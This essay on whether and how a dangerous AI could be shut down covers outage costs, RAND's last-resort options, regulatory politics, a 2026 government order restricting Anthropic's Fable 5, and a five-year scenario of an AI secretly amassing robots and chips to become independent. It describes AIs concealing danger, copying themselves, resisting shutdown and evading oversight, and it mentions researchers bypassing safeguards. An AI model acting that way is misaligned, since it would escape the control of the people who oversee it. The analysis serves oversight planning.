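People who hear about dangerous AI often ask why nobody could just unplug it. A 2023 argument about "un-unpluggability" lists six properties that would make this hard. A system might gain power too quickly for anyone to react, or conceal the danger. It might have backups, defend itself or spread by making copies. Or people might depend on it so heavily that they could not bear to lose it.

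Unlike the other properties, dependence requires no cunning from the AI. People create it themselves by connecting a system to things they value, as they did with banks that became too big to fail. Everyone who would lose income or comfort then has a reason to oppose a shutdown, so people may be unable to agree on one. On this argument, dependence is likely to become a problem sooner than the other properties, partly because people may grow fond of AI companions or worry about their welfare.

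Two accidents give some idea of the cost. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that hit 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024). The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly (*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion*, 2024). Average losses ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals it had data for. Most of the affected services came back within six hours, but about 8 percent were down for more than two days.

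Amazon's cloud failed in northern Virginia on October 19 and 20, 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two automated programs that update internet addresses fell out of sync, and one deleted every address for a widely used database. The automation could not repair the mistake, so engineers fixed it by hand. They restored the database in under three hours, but other services had failed in the meantime, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging app Signal stopped working and that Slack and Zoom had problems. CRN's *Amazon's Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And 'Apology'* gives a preliminary estimate of up to $581 million in insured losses.

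Yet the virtual machines that customers had already started in Virginia kept running. An AI on one of them might have lost its database and the ability to start new copies there, but it would not have stopped. A shutdown can therefore do a great deal of damage without stopping the AI it is meant to stop.

These losses are small next to the catastrophe that a shutdown might prevent. If it costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* with probability *p*, it is worth ordering when

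*p* > *C*/*L*.

If *C* is the $5.4 billion from the CrowdStrike estimate and *L* is one year of American output, about $30 trillion, the shutdown is worthwhile as long as its chance of preventing the loss is more than about one in 5,500. Even if it cost 100 times as much, a chance of one in 55 would justify it.

An official may still hesitate to order a shutdown, because the disruption would be certain and visible, while a catastrophe that never happened would look the same as a false alarm. Both accidents were also short, and everyone expected the systems to come back. Switching off an AI for good would be far more disruptive in places where nobody remembered how to do its work. Amazon's engineers knew their systems well but had no established procedure for one of the failures and had to try several remedies. Advance notice of a shutdown would help hospitals and banks prepare, but it would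 also warn the AI.

### RAND's last resorts

If people waited until an AI had spread around the world, they would have only drastic options. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assessed three that the United States might carry out alone at short notice and found none of them reliable.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that would damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. People could lose their electricity while the computers in data centres survived, because the buildings' walls might shield them. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

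Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard to do. The networks that carry most traffic belong to many companies, and most of the important ones are probably outside the United States. The internet's central directory of names looks easier to shut down, since nine of its 12 root operators have their headquarters in America, but local copies would keep much of it working for about a day, and a capable AI could manage without names. Cutting physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate them.

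The third option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to find and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, partly because defenders could give their programs whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. It is also the most speculative option, and a program with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might escape control as well.

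Vermeer concludes that governments should plan with one another before a crisis and put most of their effort into prevention. His pessimism applies mainly to the end of the dependent phase, because he imagines an AI that has spread worldwide and may be able to function without human maintainers. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he says would probably work better if authorities could identify specific targets. While an AI still needs technicians and spare parts, people can use these gentler measures if they know where it is.

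### If one country says no

Governments might also hold back from regulating because they expect others to go ahead. Binder thinks regulation could slow an industrial explosion but would struggle to stop it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to give them up, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and Binder expects that someone would go ahead because the profits would be enormous.

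The cost of a pause depends on when it happens. If industry doubles every *T* years, a country that stops for *d* years while its rival continues will find the rival larger by a factor of

2^(*d*/*T*).

Once industry is doubling every year, a rival that keeps building would grow 41 percent during a six-month pause. Early in the build-up, when Binder expects electricity output to take about four years to double for the first time, the rival would grow only 9 percent. Governments that stopped to investigate would therefore fall behind least at the start, when they would have the least evidence that they needed to stop.

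Binder's argument is strongest against a permanent ban on the whole technology. A country gives up much less by stopping one dangerous AI, because it can go on using others. He also says that an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere", which is more convincing for a mature economy than for its first factories. A permissive country would still need advanced chips, and only a few governments control their supply. An agreement among those governments could hold for some years, although the chip controls on China suggest that some chips would still get through.

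Britain has proposed starting with shared principles. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a speech the UK Prime Minister's Office published in November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

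The G20 is a sensible place to try this, since it includes the United States, China and the European Union, though not Taiwan. Disclosing incidents would make problems easier to notice, and a shared principle would give one government grounds to ask another to switch something off. But G20 declarations are not binding, and countries would still profit from letting the factories in. To answer Binder, the members would also have to agree on what a country would lose by letting them in, such as its supply of chips.

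### Who could order a stop in late 2026

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers without asking anyone, and a company can stop using one, but a government needs legal authority to restrict one. The American government tested the limits of that authority in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm on June 12, it received a Commerce Department order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. They were offline by midnight,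 the R Street Institute reports.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern. The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 the Commerce Secretary wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*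 (2026).

The episode shows that a government can be willing to act and that a closed model can go offline within hours. But it was an easy case, because Anthropic obeyed, its other models stayed available, and Fable had been live for only three days, which the research firm Gartner thought had limited the harm to customers. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the order was close to a false alarm, and officials may be slower to act next time.

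The order also controlled who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them. The company's American staff could have kept using Fable. If the danger had come from the model's own aims, the order would have left it running inside Anthropic, where it could perhaps do the most harm.

Its legal basis was also shaky. The department had often used such letters to control chip exports, as Just Security explains, but Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department applied a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries to foreigners from every country. Export law also covers the "release" of technology, but someone who sends Fable a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The essay calls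 treating that as a release "a considerable stretch." A company challenged the order in court on June 23, and the department withdrew it a week later.

Four members of Congress from both parties sent the department 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence it had, whether it had tested other companies' models to the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume. A law written for the purpose could settle such questions in advance. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to such a law, since it lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

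By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for such a law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they require:

- The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
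- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

For an AI with hidden aims, evaluators may matter more than licences. A developer can run a model inside the company for months before releasing it, and a release licence doesn't cover what the model does there.

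None of the three is law, and the recent record is discouraging. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator John Kennedy's bill for an AI "kill switch" had no timetable for a vote either (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The White House has moved faster. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

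### One firm over five years

Suppose an AI secretly wants to become independent and runs an American company for an owner who rarely checks on it. It buys humanoid robots at $30,000 each, the price Binder assumes, though Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. As before, world production of humanoids starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually. The firm's purchases are invented to show how the signals and the remaining options change.

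| Year | What the firm does | What people could notice | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sells software, rents cloud servers | Ordinary bank and cloud records | The owner, a bank or a cloud provider, within days |
| 2 | Buys 1,000 robots, applies for 100 megawatts of power | The application; 5 percent of the world's new robots | Refusing the permit or the grid connection |
| 3 | Buys 9,000 robots, builds a data centre | Building work; over a fifth of new robots | Refusing to sell it robots, transformers or chips |
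| 4 | Buys 20,000 robots, switches on 80,000 chips | Heavy power use with very few staff | Cutting the power, refusing spare parts |
| 5 | Buys 70,000 robots, installs solar panels and batteries | Satellite images; 44 percent of new robots | Refusing new chips, sending in the police |

The robots cost $3 billion, and the chips cost another $3.2 billion at $40,000 each. Together, they cost about a fifth of what outsiders invest every year in Binder's slower example of growth from a small seed. By Karnofsky's estimate, the chips could run 800,000 human-level AIs, and the robots could do the work of about 400,000 people. The firm would still be far from self-sufficient because it could not make its own chips.

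In the first year almost anyone involved could stop the firm, but nobody has a reason to. The best opportunity comes in the second year, when the firm has to tell the power company and the planning authority what it wants to build, and a refusal would do the public very little harm. But both would ask about electricity and land, not about who makes the firm's decisions, and the fact that an AI runs the company is not normally grounds to refuse.

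By the third year, the robot makers know more than the government does. One customer is buying more than a fifth of the world's robots, which should make them curious, but they are also earning a lot of money from the sales. In the fourth year, the power company can still shut down the site, though by then hospitals and banks may be using the firm's software and would object to a shutdown. By the fifth year, the site no longer needs the grid. Refusing to sell it chips would take years to have an effect, so stopping it quickly would require sending people into the site.

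Officials' legal position hardly improves as the evidence grows. The firm and its owner are American, so neither an order about foreign users nor the November rule on renting out chips would stop the firm. Officials would need a court to find that it had broken some other law, and a careful AI might not have broken any.

One remedy would be to make the grid connection in the second year conditional on an annual drill, in which the firm switched its AI off for a few days and showed that its staff could run the business or close it safely. An honest company could plan for this at a modest cost, and its customers would learn to cope without the AI. If a firm could not pass, the problem would be known long before it bought its solar panels. An AI that was waiting to replace human institutions might still allow every shutdown, as long as it expected somebody to switch it back on. The drill would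 therefore test whether people could still stop the AI, but would not reveal its goals.
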